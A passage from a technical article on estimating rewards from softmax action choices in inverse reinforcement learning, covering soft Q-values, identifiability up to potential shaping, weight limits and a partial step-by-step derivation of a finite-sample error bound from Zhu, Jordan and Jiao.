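# Error bounds for rewards estimated from softmax action choices

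## Softmax choice and what an error bound says

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring an agent's reward from its behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning takes the reward as given and looks for good behaviour. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) describes applications including learning helicopter manoeuvres from an expert pilot and predicting the routes of taxis.

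Inferring an agent's values from its choices requires an assumption about how values affect behaviour. A common one is softmax choice, in which the probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of its value, so the agent takes better actions more often but not always. Under that assumption, we can estimate the values from a record of choices. An error bound is a theorem that limits how far this estimate is likely to be from the true values.

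### States, actions and choice values

The usual setting is a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, the probability $P(s'|s,a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, a reward $r(s,a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, the weight on reward one step later. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy $\pi(a|s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state.

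*Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines* (Rust, 1987) studies a real decision of this kind. Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance for the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin, decided each month whether to keep or replace each bus's engine. The state is the mileage since the last replacement, the actions are "keep" and "replace", and the reward is the negative of the cost. Replacing an engine is expensive up front, but it resets the mileage to zero, and a low-mileage engine is cheaper to run.

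So the immediate reward is a poor guide to which action is better. What matters is the choice value $Q(s,a)$, the expected total reward from taking $a$ in $s$ and choosing well afterwards. A softmax agent acts on it as follows:

$$\pi(a|s)=\frac{\exp(Q(s,a)/\tau)}{\sum_b \exp(Q(s,b)/\tau)}$$

The temperature $\tau$ sets how noisy the choices are. When $\tau$ is near zero, the agent almost always takes the best action, and when $\tau$ is very high, it picks nearly at random.

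"Choosing well afterwards" has two readings. The optimal $Q$ assumes the best possible action at every later step:

$$Q^*(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\max_b Q^*(s',b)$$

The soft $Q$ assumes that the agent will go on making softmax choices. It replaces the maximum with a smoothed version:

$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)V(s'),\qquad V(s)=\tau\log\sum_b\exp(Q(s,b)/\tau)$$

The smoothed value $V(s)$ equals the average value of the agent's noisy choice plus $\tau$ times the entropy of its choice probabilities, a measure of how spread out they are. Suppose $\gamma=0.9$, $\tau=1$, and an action gives no immediate reward but always leads to a state with three actions worth 1, 0 and -1. Its optimal $Q$ is $0.9\times 1=0.9$. A softmax agent in the later state gets 0.575 on average, and the entropy of its choice is 0.832, so $V=1.407$ and the soft $Q$ is 1.267. The same rewards therefore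 give different choice values under the two definitions of $Q$, so anyone converting estimated values back into rewards has to know which one the agent used.

### Three actions and a thousand choices

The example used throughout has one state and three actions, top, middle and bottom, with choice values 1, 0 and -1 and a temperature of 1. The exponentials of the values are 2.718, 1 and 0.368, which sum to 4.086, so the agent picks top with probability 0.665, middle with probability 0.245 and bottom with probability 0.090. An observer who knows none of these numbers watches 1,000 independent choices.

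The observer can undo the softmax with a logarithm. For any two actions the denominators cancel, which leaves

$$\log\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi(b|s)}=\frac{Q(s,a)-Q(s,b)}{\tau}$$

If the counts match their expected values of 665, 245 and 90, the estimated differences are $\log(665/245)=0.999$ and $\log(245/90)=1.001$. The true differences are both 1, and the small errors come from rounding to whole choices. A real sample will have larger errors. For example, counts of 650, 255 and 95 would not be unusual, and they give differences of 0.936 and 0.987. An error bound limits how large such errors can be.

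However many choices an observer sees, they can't determine the absolute level or the scale of the agent's values. At temperature 1, values of 11, 10 and 9 produce the same choice probabilities as 1, 0 and -1, so the observer can learn only the differences between values. Values of 2, 0 and -2 at temperature 2 also produce those probabilities, so the observer can learn the differences only relative to the temperature. Setting $\tau=1$ is a convention that measures value in units of the agent's noise.

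### Why the noise is useful

An agent's mistakes help an observer estimate its rewards because they carry information about how much better one action is than another. A perfectly optimal agent would pick top 1,000 times out of 1,000, whether top beat middle by 1, by 1,000 or by a thousandth. The observer would learn which action is best but not by how much, and more data would not help. *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods* (Neu and Szepesvári, 2012) points out that if a reward explains an optimal expert's behaviour, so does the same reward multiplied by any positive number, and so does a reward of zero everywhere, under which no action is ever a mistake. Because of this ambiguity, *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) begins by characterising the whole set of rewards for which a given policy is optimal.

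With softmax choice, the agent takes middle instead of top at a rate that depends on how much worse middle is. A wider gap makes the mistake rarer, and the frequency of the mistake measures the gap. The amount of noise matters too, as the choice probabilities for the same three values show:

| Temperature | Top | Middle | Bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | below 0.00001 |
| 0.5 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 |
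| 1 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| 5 | 0.402 | 0.329 | 0.269 |

At temperature 0.1, about 96 in every 100 samples of 1,000 choices would contain only top, and the observer would face the same problem as with an optimal agent. At temperature 5, every action turns up often, but the value difference is five times the log ratio, so any error in the log ratio becomes an error five times as large in the value difference.

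In the bus data Rust studied, Zurcher replaced engines at mileages ranging from 82,400 to 387,300. If mileage were all that mattered and he acted optimally, he would have replaced every engine at the same threshold mileage. Rust concluded that Zurcher must have seen things about each bus that the records left out. Including these unrecorded influences in the model also let Rust estimate more parameters of the cost function. Without them, the model reduces all replacement behaviour to one threshold, from which he could have recovered at most one parameter.

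### Where the model comes from

The softmax formula is older than inverse reinforcement learning. *Quantal Choice Analysis* (McFadden, 1976) traces it to two lines of work. In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed that people draw a random score for each alternative and take the highest. In 1959 R. Duncan Luce instead took as an axiom that the relative odds between two alternatives stay the same when further alternatives become available. In the running example, the odds of top against middle are 2.718 to 1 whether or not bottom is available. Luce's axiom implies that choice probabilities are proportional to some positive score for each alternative, and the softmax is the case where that score is the exponential of the value.

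McFadden's own contribution was to say exactly when the two lines meet. Let the agent take the action with the largest $Q(s,a)+\varepsilon(a)$, where the $\varepsilon(a)$ are independent random shocks with a common distribution. The result is the softmax if and only if that distribution is the one with $\Pr(\varepsilon<y)=\exp(-e^{-y})$, up to shift and scale. McFadden called it a Weibull distribution, and most authors now call it Gumbel. One direction takes a line of calculus. The probability that action $a$ comes out on top with a total of $t$, integrated over all $t$, is

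$$\int e^{-(t-Q(s,a))}\exp\Big(-e^{-t}\sum_b e^{Q(s,b)}\Big)\,dt=\frac{e^{Q(s,a)}}{\sum_b e^{Q(s,b)}}$$

On this account the agent is not making mistakes at all. It maximises something that the observer sees only in part.

Luce's axiom has a well-known weakness, which McFadden credits to a 1960 objection by the economist Gérard Debreu. If people are indifferent between a bicycle and a pony, and a second bicycle of another colour is added, half of them should still choose the pony. A softmax with three equal values gives the pony a probability of only one third. It treats near-duplicates as independent options, so it predicts too many choices of the duplicated kind.

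McFadden's model was static. Rust extended it to decisions with consequences by adding the expected future value of each action to its immediate reward in the same formula. He also insisted that the agent's planning account for the noise. He argued that computing an optimal rule and then adding random error to it is inconsistent, because the modelled agent would have planned for behaviour it does not follow. This is a reason to prefer the soft $Q$. When the shocks are Gumbel with mean zero, $V(s)$ is exactly the expected value of the highest sum of soft $Q$ and shock across the actions. Entropy counts as a gain because an agent that will see its shocks before choosing benefits from having several good options.

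Zeng, Hong and Garcia (2024), in *Structural Estimation of Markov Decision Processes in High-Dimensional State Space with Finite-Time Guarantees*, explain the link to machine learning. An agent that maximises reward plus the entropy of its own policy, with no hidden shocks, makes choices with the same probabilities as Rust's agent under Gumbel shocks, so choice data alone cannot distinguish the two. One can interpret the entropy term as a penalty for the effort of processing information, since a precise choice takes more effort than a random one.

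Work on inverse reinforcement learning has often used the optimal $Q$. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, made the likelihood of an observed action proportional to $\exp(\alpha Q^*(s,a))$, where $\alpha$ expresses confidence in the expert's ability and $1/\alpha$ is the temperature. They combined this likelihood with a prior over rewards to get a probability distribution over the expert's reward. Neu and Szepesvári used the same formula but assumed that the expert is optimal. They used the softmax as a smooth approximation to the optimal policy so that they could adjust the reward by gradient steps until the predicted policy matched the observed one. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked with probabilities of whole trajectories instead of single actions.

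None of this shows how wrong the estimate may be after a given number of choices. Rust could rely on the standard theory of maximum likelihood, under which the estimates converge to the truth and their errors become approximately normal as the data grow without limit. But that theory guarantees nothing at $n=1{,}000$. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) gives a finite-sample error bound for softmax choices based on the optimal $Q$.

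### How to read a high-probability bound

Their result has a standard form: with probability at least $1-\delta$, the error is at most $\varepsilon$. A simpler statement of the same form shows how it works. Let the observer estimate only the probability of top, using its observed frequency. Hoeffding's inequality, a basic result about averages of bounded random quantities, puts the probability that the frequency misses the truth by more than $\varepsilon$ at no more than $2\exp(-2n\varepsilon^2)$. Setting that equal to $\delta$ and solving gives

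$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

For $n=1{,}000$ and $\delta=0.05$ this is 0.043, so with probability at least 0.95 the frequency of top will fall between 0.622 and 0.708. Because the inequality holds whatever the true probability is, the bound is wider than this example needs. About 95 percent of samples here land within 0.029 of the true probability.

The true values are fixed, and the estimate varies because the sampled choices vary. If many observers each watched their own 1,000 choices and computed their own estimates, at least a fraction $1-\delta$ of them would be within $\varepsilon$ of the truth. An observer with one data set cannot tell whether its own estimate is that close. Ramachandran and Amir instead compute a probability for each possible reward given the one data set observed. That is often a more natural thing to want, but unlike the bound, it depends on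 a prior.

The limit widens slowly as we demand more certainty, because it depends on $\delta$ through a logarithm. Cutting $\delta$ a hundredfold, from 0.05 to 0.0005, widens it only from 0.043 to 0.064.

The number $n$ counts observed choices, or trajectories in models of whole trajectories. A thousand choices in one state give fairly good estimates of two value differences. If the same thousand choices are spread over a hundred states with unrelated values, there are only ten per state, and the estimates are much less accurate. Bounds account for this through the number of unknown parameters, $d$. The bound of Zhu and colleagues depends on $d$ and $\delta$ through $\sqrt{(d+\log(1/\delta))/n}$.

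An error bound also has to specify how error is measured, since an estimate of several values can be wrong in several ways at once. The estimate from the sample with counts of 650, 255 and 95 understates the gap between top and middle by 0.064, between middle and bottom by 0.013, and between top and bottom by 0.077. One could report the largest of these errors. Zhu and colleagues use a norm that amounts here to the root-mean-square error in the value differences over all nine ordered pairs of actions, including each action paired with itself. In this sample it is 0.048, so a guarantee of 0.05 in that norm would not ensure that every difference is accurate to within 0.05. With many states, the norm also averages over the observed states, so a large error in a state that the agent seldom visits may barely affect it. Raising all three estimates by the same amount leaves the norm unchanged, as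 it should, since choices carry no information about a common shift.

Both bounds shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, because the variance of an average of $n$ independent observations falls as $1/n$ and its typical error is the square root of that variance. Halving the error takes four times the data, and one more correct decimal place takes a hundred times. In the example, the limit on the frequency of top falls from 0.043 at 1,000 choices to 0.021 at 4,000 and 0.0043 at 100,000. How much data is enough also depends on the factor in front of $1/\sqrt n$. Hoeffding's inequality gives this factor explicitly, but Zhu and colleagues state their bound with an unspecified constant $C$, so the bound alone is not enough to calculate a number for a thousand choices.

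## Choosing the parameters and fitting the model

An observer has to choose which unknown numbers to estimate before bounding the error in their estimates. In the three-action example, these numbers are the three choice values. A problem with thousands of states has too many choice values to estimate one by one, so the observer usually describes each state-action pair by a known vector of $d$ features, $\phi(s,a)$, and estimates one weight for each feature. The weights form the parameter $\theta$.

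### What is linear in the features

The weighted sum $\theta^\top\phi(s,a)$ can stand for the choice value or for the reward. Zhu and colleagues let it stand for the choice value, so that $Q(s,a)=\theta^\top\phi(s,a)$. Call this the linear-Q model. With the temperature at 1, the maximum-likelihood estimate from $n$ observed choices $(s_i,a_i)$ minimises the average negative log-likelihood

$$\ell(\theta)=-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[\theta^\top\phi(s_i,a_i)-\log\sum_b\exp(\theta^\top\phi(s_i,b))\Big]$$

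This is multinomial logistic regression, which any standard statistics package can fit. Its gradient is

$$\nabla\ell(\theta)=-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[\phi(s_i,a_i)-\sum_b\pi_\theta(b|s_i)\,\phi(s_i,b)\Big]$$

The term in brackets is the features of the action the agent took minus the average features the model predicts in that state. At an unconstrained minimum the gradient is zero, so the fitted model reproduces the average features in the data. The gradient at the true parameter is called the score. It is zero on average because the agent chooses with the model's probabilities at that parameter, and its size in a given sample measures the sampling noise.

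Differentiating once more gives the Fisher information:

$$F(\theta)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sum_b\pi_\theta(b|s_i)\,\big(\phi(s_i,b)-\bar\phi_i\big)\big(\phi(s_i,b)-\bar\phi_i\big)^\top,\qquad \bar\phi_i=\sum_b\pi_\theta(b|s_i)\,\phi(s_i,b)$$

The Hessian of $\ell$ is an average of covariance matrices, which are positive semidefinite, so $\ell$ is convex and every local minimum is global. The Hessian depends on the observed states but not on the observed actions, so someone who knew $\theta$ and the states could compute it without knowing what the agent chose.

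In the running example, let each action have its own feature, equal to 1 for that action and 0 for the others. These are called one-hot features, and they make the weights identical to the choice values, $\theta=(1,0,-1)$. The Fisher information is then

$$F=\begin{pmatrix}0.223&-0.163&-0.060\\-0.163&0.185&-0.022\\-0.060&-0.022&0.082\end{pmatrix}$$

The entry for bottom is small because the agent rarely picks it. For the sample with counts of 650, 255 and 95, the gradient is zero when the fitted probabilities equal the observed frequencies. Constraining the weights to sum to zero then gives 0.953, 0.017 and -0.970. The gaps between consecutive weights are 0.936 and 0.987, as before.

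Features can also link the values of different actions. Suppose the observer knows that the three values are evenly spaced and uses a single feature equal to 1, 0 and -1 for top, middle and bottom. All the data then go towards estimating one weight, whose true value is 1. The same sample gives an estimate of 0.953 for both gaps between adjacent values. But if the values were not evenly spaced, more data would not correct the resulting error.

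The alternative is to make the reward linear, $r(s,a)=\theta^\top\phi(s,a)$, and derive the choice values from it. For an agent that plans with soft $Q$, this means solving the soft Bellman equation (the two equations given earlier for soft $Q$ and $V$) with this reward. The solutions are written $Q_\theta$ and $V_\theta$.

The observer then minimises

$$\ell_r(\theta)=-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big[Q_\theta(s_i,a_i)-V_\theta(s_i)\big]$$

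$Q_\theta$ has no closed form in general, so each candidate $\theta$ requires solving the soft Bellman equation again. Even when the reward is linear in $\theta$, the choice values need not be. For example, the action from earlier gives no immediate reward and leads to the three-action state. If $\gamma=0.9$ and the values in that state are $\theta$, 0 and $-\theta$, the action's soft $Q$ is 0.989 at $\theta=0$, 1.267 at $\theta=1$ and 1.929 at $\theta=2$. Raising $\theta$ from 0 to 1 adds 0.278, while raising it from 1 to 2 adds 0.662.

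The gradient of $\ell_r$ has the same form as that of $\ell$, but with $\phi(s,a)$ replaced by the expected discounted sum of features that the agent collects by taking $a$ in $s$ and following its softmax policy afterwards. These sums depend on $\theta$, and under random transitions $\ell_r$ can be nonconvex, as Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) show in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

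The linear-Q model is much easier to fit. It does not use the transition probabilities, and the fit is the same whether the agent plans with the optimal $Q$ or the soft $Q$. Its weakness is that it assumes $Q$ is linear in a known list of features. Using a separate feature for each state-action pair guarantees this, but then $d$ equals the number of states times the number of actions. Assuming a linear reward is often easier to justify, because a designer may know what an agent could care about (fuel, time, collisions) without knowing how those things add up over the future.

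Fitting $Q$ also means the reward must be worked out afterwards, and the result can be poor. Zeng and colleagues compared their method, which fits a reward directly, with IQ-Learn, which fits a soft $Q$ and computes the reward from it. Each method inferred a reward from a single demonstration by a simulated four-legged robot, and that reward was then used to train a robot with different dynamics. The second robot scored -1.04 with the IQ-Learn reward, 187.69 with the directly fitted reward, and 320.15 with the true reward. The comparison covers only one pair of robots. The directly fitted reward also depended only on the state, which itself tends to help transfer, so the gap is not all due to the choice between fitting $Q$ and fitting the reward.

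### Differences the choices do not reveal

Adding a constant to every value in a state changes no choice, so some changes to $\theta$ have no effect on the likelihood. The difference matrix shows which ones:

$$\Sigma=\frac{1}{n|A|^2}\sum_{i=1}^n\sum_{a}\sum_{b}\big(\phi(s_i,a)-\phi(s_i,b)\big)\big(\phi(s_i,a)-\phi(s_i,b)\big)^\top$$

Here $|A|$ is the number of actions. The norm of an error $x$, $\|x\|_\Sigma=\sqrt{x^\top\Sigma x}$, is the root-mean-square error in value differences described earlier. It is zero whenever $x^\top\phi(s_i,a)$ is the same for all actions in each observed state. The Fisher information is zero in exactly the same directions, because softmax choice gives every action a positive probability. With one-hot features in one state, the only such direction is $(1,1,1)$, so each row of $F$ above sums to zero.

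Zhu and colleagues remove the ambiguity by requiring the weights to sum to zero. In the one-state example, this rules out 11, 10 and 9 and keeps 1, 0 and -1, and no two different weight vectors that sum to zero give the same choices.

With other features, requiring the weights to sum to zero can constrain them too little or too much. If a second state has three actions and three one-hot features of its own, there are six weights in all. Adding 5 to every weight in one state and subtracting 5 from every weight in the other keeps the total at zero and doesn't change the choice probabilities. Each state has its own undetermined constant, and one equation can't fix both. In the evenly spaced model, the data already determine the only weight, but the rule forces it to be zero, so the fitted agent picks all three actions equally often.

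One remedy that works for any features is to take the shortest of all the weight vectors that give the same choices in the observed states. Another is to pick a reference action in each state and subtract its features from those of the other actions, so that every value is measured relative to the reference.

The bound of Zhu and colleagues also contains a ridge term, which replaces $\Sigma$ with $\Sigma+\lambda I$, where $\lambda$ is a small number and $I$ is the identity matrix. Under the new norm, every nonzero error has positive length, including one along $(1,1,1)$. The ridge term also adds $\lambda B^2$ under the square root of the bound, where $B$ is the largest length that $\theta$ may have. This adds no information about the undetermined directions. It only allows for the worst case, since two vectors of length at most $B$ can't be more than $2B$ apart. For pairwise comparisons,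 Zhu and colleagues suggest a $\lambda$ that shrinks as $1/n$, which keeps the extra term no larger than the rest of the bound. In the one-hot case they can set $\lambda$ to zero.

Setting $\tau=1$ fixes the scale of the values, but it also means that, for the same underlying values, a less noisy agent has larger weights. For example, an agent with values 1, 0 and -1 and a temperature of 0.1 has weights of 10, 0 and -10 under this convention.

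### Rewards that explain the same choices

The undetermined constants may look like bookkeeping, since the observer can set them to zero and still predict every choice in the data. They matter for the reward. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, work out every reward that could lie behind a given softmax policy. Suppose the observer knows the policy exactly, along with the transition probabilities, the discount factor and the temperature. Then for any function $v$ of the state there is exactly one reward that produces the policy and has $v$ as its soft value:

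$$r(s,a)=\tau\log\pi(a|s)+v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\,v(s')$$

Setting $v$ to zero always gives one possible reward, which is the temperature times the log-probabilities. In the running example, its values are -0.408, -1.408 and -2.408.

Any two rewards on this list differ by a term $f(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)f(s')$, and adding such a term is called potential shaping. Shaping does not change the choice probabilities. If it raises the soft value of every state $s$ by $f(s)$, then the future part of $Q(s,a)$ rises by $\gamma$ times the expected $f$ at the next state. This cancels the amount that shaping subtracted, so $Q(s,a)$ rises by $f(s)$ for every action. $V(s)$ then rises by $f(s)$, consistent with the assumption, and the choice probabilities stay the same. Potential shaping was already known to preserve optimal policies. Cao and colleagues add that for a softmax agent in a fixed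 environment, no other change of reward preserves the policy.

Counting unknowns also shows that the likelihood leaves $|S|$ constants undetermined. There are $|S||A|$ rewards, one for each state and action, but a policy supplies only $|S|(|A|-1)$ independent probabilities, because the probabilities in each state sum to one.

Suppose top leads from the example's state to a second state, middle and bottom leave the agent where it is, and every action in the second state leads back. With $\gamma=0.9$, if we subtract 9 from the reward for top and add 10 to every reward in the second state, the agent loses 9 when it takes top and gains $0.9\times10=9$ in discounted reward one step later, so it behaves exactly as before. An observer therefore can't tell whether the agent likes top for its own reward or for the rewards that follow.

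Data from a different situation can settle this, but more data from the same agent cannot. An agent with the same original rewards and $\gamma=0.5$ would not be indifferent to that change, since it would lose 9 and gain only 5. Cao and colleagues prove that the policies of two softmax agents with the same reward but different discount factors or transition probabilities determine that reward up to a single overall constant, if their situations differ enough. This condition concerns a system of $|S||A|$ linear equations in $2|S|$ unknowns, and it holds in this two-state example. When the two situations are nearly alike, the system is close to singular, and small errors in the estimated policies cause large errors in the estimated reward.

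A deadline can serve the same purpose. An agent that stops after $T$ steps weighs the future differently as the end approaches, so its early and late choices act like observations of two different agents. If the reward does not change over time and the observer knows the payoff at the end, the observer can again recover the reward up to a constant, under conditions given by Cao and colleagues. For example, a deadline of $m+1$ steps is enough in an environment without randomness where the agent can stay in its starting state and can reach every other state within $m$ moves.

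The remaining ambiguity doesn't matter for predicting the same agent in the same environment, because any reward on the list works for that. However, *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) concludes that a recovered reward carries over to new transition laws only if the observer has identified it up to a constant.

All of this relies on noise in the agent's choices. An expert who never errs, like the perfectly optimal agent described earlier, shows which action is best but not by how much. The softmax agent's policy determines the rewards up to $|S|$ free numbers, whereas an error-free expert's policy only constrains them through inequalities. If the error-free expert strictly prefers its action in every state, all $|S||A|$ rewards can vary slightly and independently without changing the policy. With such an expert, an estimate has to be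 a set of rewards and its error a distance between sets, so the softmax bounds, which concern a single parameter, would make no sense.

### Why the weights need a limit

Even when the observer has fixed the undetermined directions, a small sample may have no finite maximum-likelihood estimate. In the example, an observer who sees only ten choices might see seven top, three middle and no bottom. Bottom is absent from 39 percent of samples of this size. With the gap between top and middle at its best value, $\log(7/3)=0.847$, the average negative log-likelihood is 0.716 when bottom is 1 below middle, 0.613 when it is 5 below and 0.61088 when it is 10 below. As the value of bottom falls further, the average approaches 0.61086 without reaching it. The likelihood would be highest if bottom had probability zero, which a softmax agent can only approach as the value of bottom goes to minus infinity.

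With 1,000 choices in one state, bottom will almost certainly be chosen at least once. With 1,000 choices spread evenly over a hundred states like this one, about 39 of the states will have no record of bottom. Sharing features makes infinite estimates less likely. Under the evenly spaced model, the same ten choices give a finite weight of 1.34, and the estimate diverges only if all ten choices are top or all ten are bottom.

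Zhu and colleagues avoid the problem by searching only among weight vectors of length at most $B$. A minimum then always exists, but in a sample like this one $B$ decides where it is:

| Limit on the length of $\theta$ | Estimated gap, top to middle | Estimated gap, middle to bottom |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.83 | 1.92 |
| 5 | 0.85 | 5.7 |
| none | 0.85 | infinite |

Both true gaps are 1. The data constrain top and middle fairly well but give only a rough lower bound on how bad bottom is. Adding a ridge penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2$ to $\ell$ has much the same effect as a limit. In this sample, a penalty with $\lambda=0.027$ gives the same estimate as a limit of 2. The $\lambda$ in the bound of Zhu and colleagues instead changes how they measure the error and does not affect the estimate.

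The limit $B$ also has to be at least the length of the true weight vector, which is 1.414 for the true weights $(1,0,-1)$. If the observer sets $B=1$, the estimated gaps converge to the wrong values, 0.86 and 0.54, as the data grow. For the same values at a temperature of 0.1, $B$ would have to be at least 14.1. An observer who does not know how noisy the agent is will want a large $B$, but the published error bound grows exponentially with $B$.

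### Errors left by the fitting algorithm

So far $\hat\theta$ has meant the exact minimiser. A computer returns some other vector, $\theta_K$, after $K$ steps of an algorithm, and its distance from the truth has two parts:

$$\|\theta_K-\theta^*\|\le\|\theta_K-\hat\theta\|+\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|$$

The first term on the right is the optimisation error, which shrinks with more computation, and the second is the statistical error, which shrinks only with more data. An error bound like the one Zhu and colleagues prove applies to the second term.

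Optimisation error is rarely a concern for the linear-Q model. In the sample with counts of 650, 255 and 95, Newton's method, starting from equal weights, comes within 0.0002 of the exact estimate after three steps, while the exact estimate differs from the true weights by up to 0.047.

The linear-reward model is harder to fit because its likelihood depends on the solution to the soft Bellman equation. Rust's method solved that equation again for every candidate parameter. *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (Zeng, Garcia and colleagues, 2022) instead alternates between improving the policy and updating the reward. At each step, the algorithm improves the policy once under the current reward, making each action's probability proportional to the exponential of its current soft $Q$. It then samples one trajectory from the expert and one from the improved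 policy, and adjusts the reward parameter to raise the expert trajectory's reward relative to the other's. The reward step size is small so that the policy can track the changing reward.

They prove that the squared gradient of the log-likelihood, averaged over $K$ steps, falls at least as fast as a constant times $K^{-1/2}$. Under this guarantee, halving the length of the gradient can take sixteen times as many steps. A small gradient means the algorithm is near a stationary point, which for a general reward function may not be the best one. If the reward is linear, their log-likelihood is concave, and every stationary point is a global maximum. Their log-likelihood is an average over the expert's true policy, which amounts to assuming unlimited demonstrations, so the theorem does not account for how many choices the observer has recorded.

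The 2024 paper by Zeng and colleagues brings in a finite set of trajectories. In the log-likelihood, it replaces the values of the next states that happened to occur with their expected values, which removes the error that a limited sample of transitions would add. For linear rewards, the resulting objective is also concave. The paper then gives a number of trajectories sufficient for the log-likelihood of the fitted model to come within $\varepsilon$ of that of the true one, with probability at least $1-\delta$:

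$$\frac{2C_r^2}{\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^2}\log\frac{2}{\delta}$$

Here the reward must lie between 0 and $C_r$. With $C_r=1$, $\gamma=0.9$, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, this comes to about 74,000 trajectories.

That figure is probably too small. The proof uses a lemma that bounds the sampling error of the log-likelihood at a fixed parameter, but applies it at the estimate, which depends on the same data. A full proof needs a bound that holds for all allowed parameters at once. Such a bound normally requires more data as the number of parameters $d$ grows, but the formula doesn't include $d$.

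Even at face value, the result concerns behaviour. A small gap in log-likelihood means that the fitted policy is close to the expert's in Kullback-Leibler divergence (a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another), averaged over the states the expert visits. Zeng and colleagues show that the reward parameter's estimate is unique if the observer already knows the true reward of one reference action in every state. Those known rewards supply $|S|$ equations, just enough to remove the freedom that potential shaping leaves. Zeng and colleagues state that they cannot guarantee that the parameter converges without these rewards. When the rewards are known, the algorithm converges to the maximum-likelihood estimate for the data at hand, but the theorem does not bound the distance between that estimate and the true reward.

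## Deriving the high-probability bound step by step

For the linear-Q model, Zhu and colleagues bound the distance between the maximum-likelihood estimate and the true parameter in Lemma 6.3. Most of their paper concerns people who compare two or more options and report which they prefer, and Lemma 6.3 extends the method to an agent whose choices are only observed. The proof bounds the curvature of the log-likelihood from below and the sampling noise from above. It connects the two bounds using the fact that the estimate fits the data at least as well as the true parameter does.

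### What the lemma states

The observer records $n$ states and the action the agent took in each. Each state comes from a fixed distribution, and the agent then makes a softmax choice with $Q(s,a)=\theta^{*\top}\phi(s,a)$ and a temperature of 1. No feature vector is longer than $L$. The true weights $\theta^*$ sum to zero and have length at most $B$, and $\hat\theta$ is the maximum-likelihood estimate among all weight vectors that meet those two conditions. Then for any $\lambda>0$, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

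$$\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|_{\Sigma+\lambda I}\;\le\; C\sqrt{\frac{|A|^2\,\big(d+\log(1/\delta)\big)}{\kappa^2 n}+\lambda B^2},\qquad \kappa=\tfrac12\,e^{-4LB}$$

Here $C$ is the unspecified constant, which does not depend on the problem. Zhu and colleagues write $\gamma$ for the curvature constant $\kappa$.

In this lemma, $\theta$ parameterizes the choice value $Q$, whereas the paper's main results on comparisons use $\theta$ for the weights of a reward. With $\lambda=0$, the lemma bounds the error in differences of $Q$, and bounding the error in the reward requires a further argument.

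Zhu and colleagues don't give a separate proof of Lemma 6.3. They write that the analysis is similar to those of two earlier lemmas, one about choices between two options and one about whole trajectories. The derivation below follows the trajectory proof except at one step where that proof fails, and there it uses the two-option proof instead.

### How sharply the likelihood curves

If the negative log-likelihood $\ell$ is nearly flat around its minimum, a little noise in the data can move the minimum a long way. The proof therefore needs $\ell$ to curve upwards by at least some fixed amount in every direction that affects the choices.

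The curvature is the Fisher information, an average of covariance matrices. The variance of a random quantity is half the expected squared difference between two independent draws of it, and the same identity for vectors gives

$$F(\theta)=\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^n\sum_a\sum_b \pi_\theta(a|s_i)\,\pi_\theta(b|s_i)\,\big(\phi(s_i,a)-\phi(s_i,b)\big)\big(\phi(s_i,a)-\phi(s_i,b)\big)^\top$$

The difference matrix $\Sigma$ is a sum of the same outer products as $F$, but with different weights. $\Sigma$ weights every pair of actions by $1/|A|^2$, while $F$ weights each pair by half the product of their probabilities. A lower bound on that product is therefore enough to compare the two matrices.

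Since no feature vector is longer than $L$ and no allowed $\theta$ is longer than $B$, every choice value lies between $-LB$ and $LB$. The exponential of a value is then at least $e^{-LB}$, and the sum in the denominator of the softmax is at most $|A|e^{LB}$. So each action has probability at least

$$\pi_\theta(a|s)\;\ge\;\frac{e^{-LB}}{|A|\,e^{LB}}=\frac{e^{-2LB}}{|A|}$$

The product of two such probabilities is at least $e^{-4LB}/|A|^2$. Putting this into the formula for $F$ gives

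$$x^\top F(\theta)\,x\;\ge\;\kappa\,\|x\|_\Sigma^2\qquad\text{for every vector }x\text{ and every allowed }\theta$$

The factor of one half in $\kappa$ is the one in front of the sum over pairs.

In the three-action example with one-hot features, $L=1$, and the smallest $B$ that admits the true weights $(1,0,-1)$ is $\sqrt2$. The argument then guarantees that each action has probability at least 0.0197. The true probability of the rarest action, bottom, is 0.090. The gap widens when two probabilities are multiplied: the guaranteed product is 0.00039, while the smallest true product, for middle and bottom, is 0.022. The resulting $\kappa$ is 0.00175.

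The limit has to hold for every allowed $\theta$, not only the true one, because the next step uses the curvature along the whole line segment from the true $\theta$ to the estimate, and the estimate's location isn't known in advance.

### Comparing the estimate with the truth

Write $\Delta=\hat\theta-\theta^*$ for the error and $g=\nabla\ell(\theta^*)$ for the score. The true weights are themselves a candidate in the search, so the estimate must fit the data at least as well as they do, which means $\ell(\hat\theta)\le\ell(\theta^*)$. Taylor's theorem and the curvature limit give an inequality in the other direction:

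$$\ell(\hat\theta)\;\ge\;\ell(\theta^*)+g^\top\Delta+\frac{\kappa}{2}\|\Delta\|_\Sigma^2$$

Together they imply

$$\frac{\kappa}{2}\|\Delta\|_\Sigma^2\;\le\;-g^\top\Delta$$

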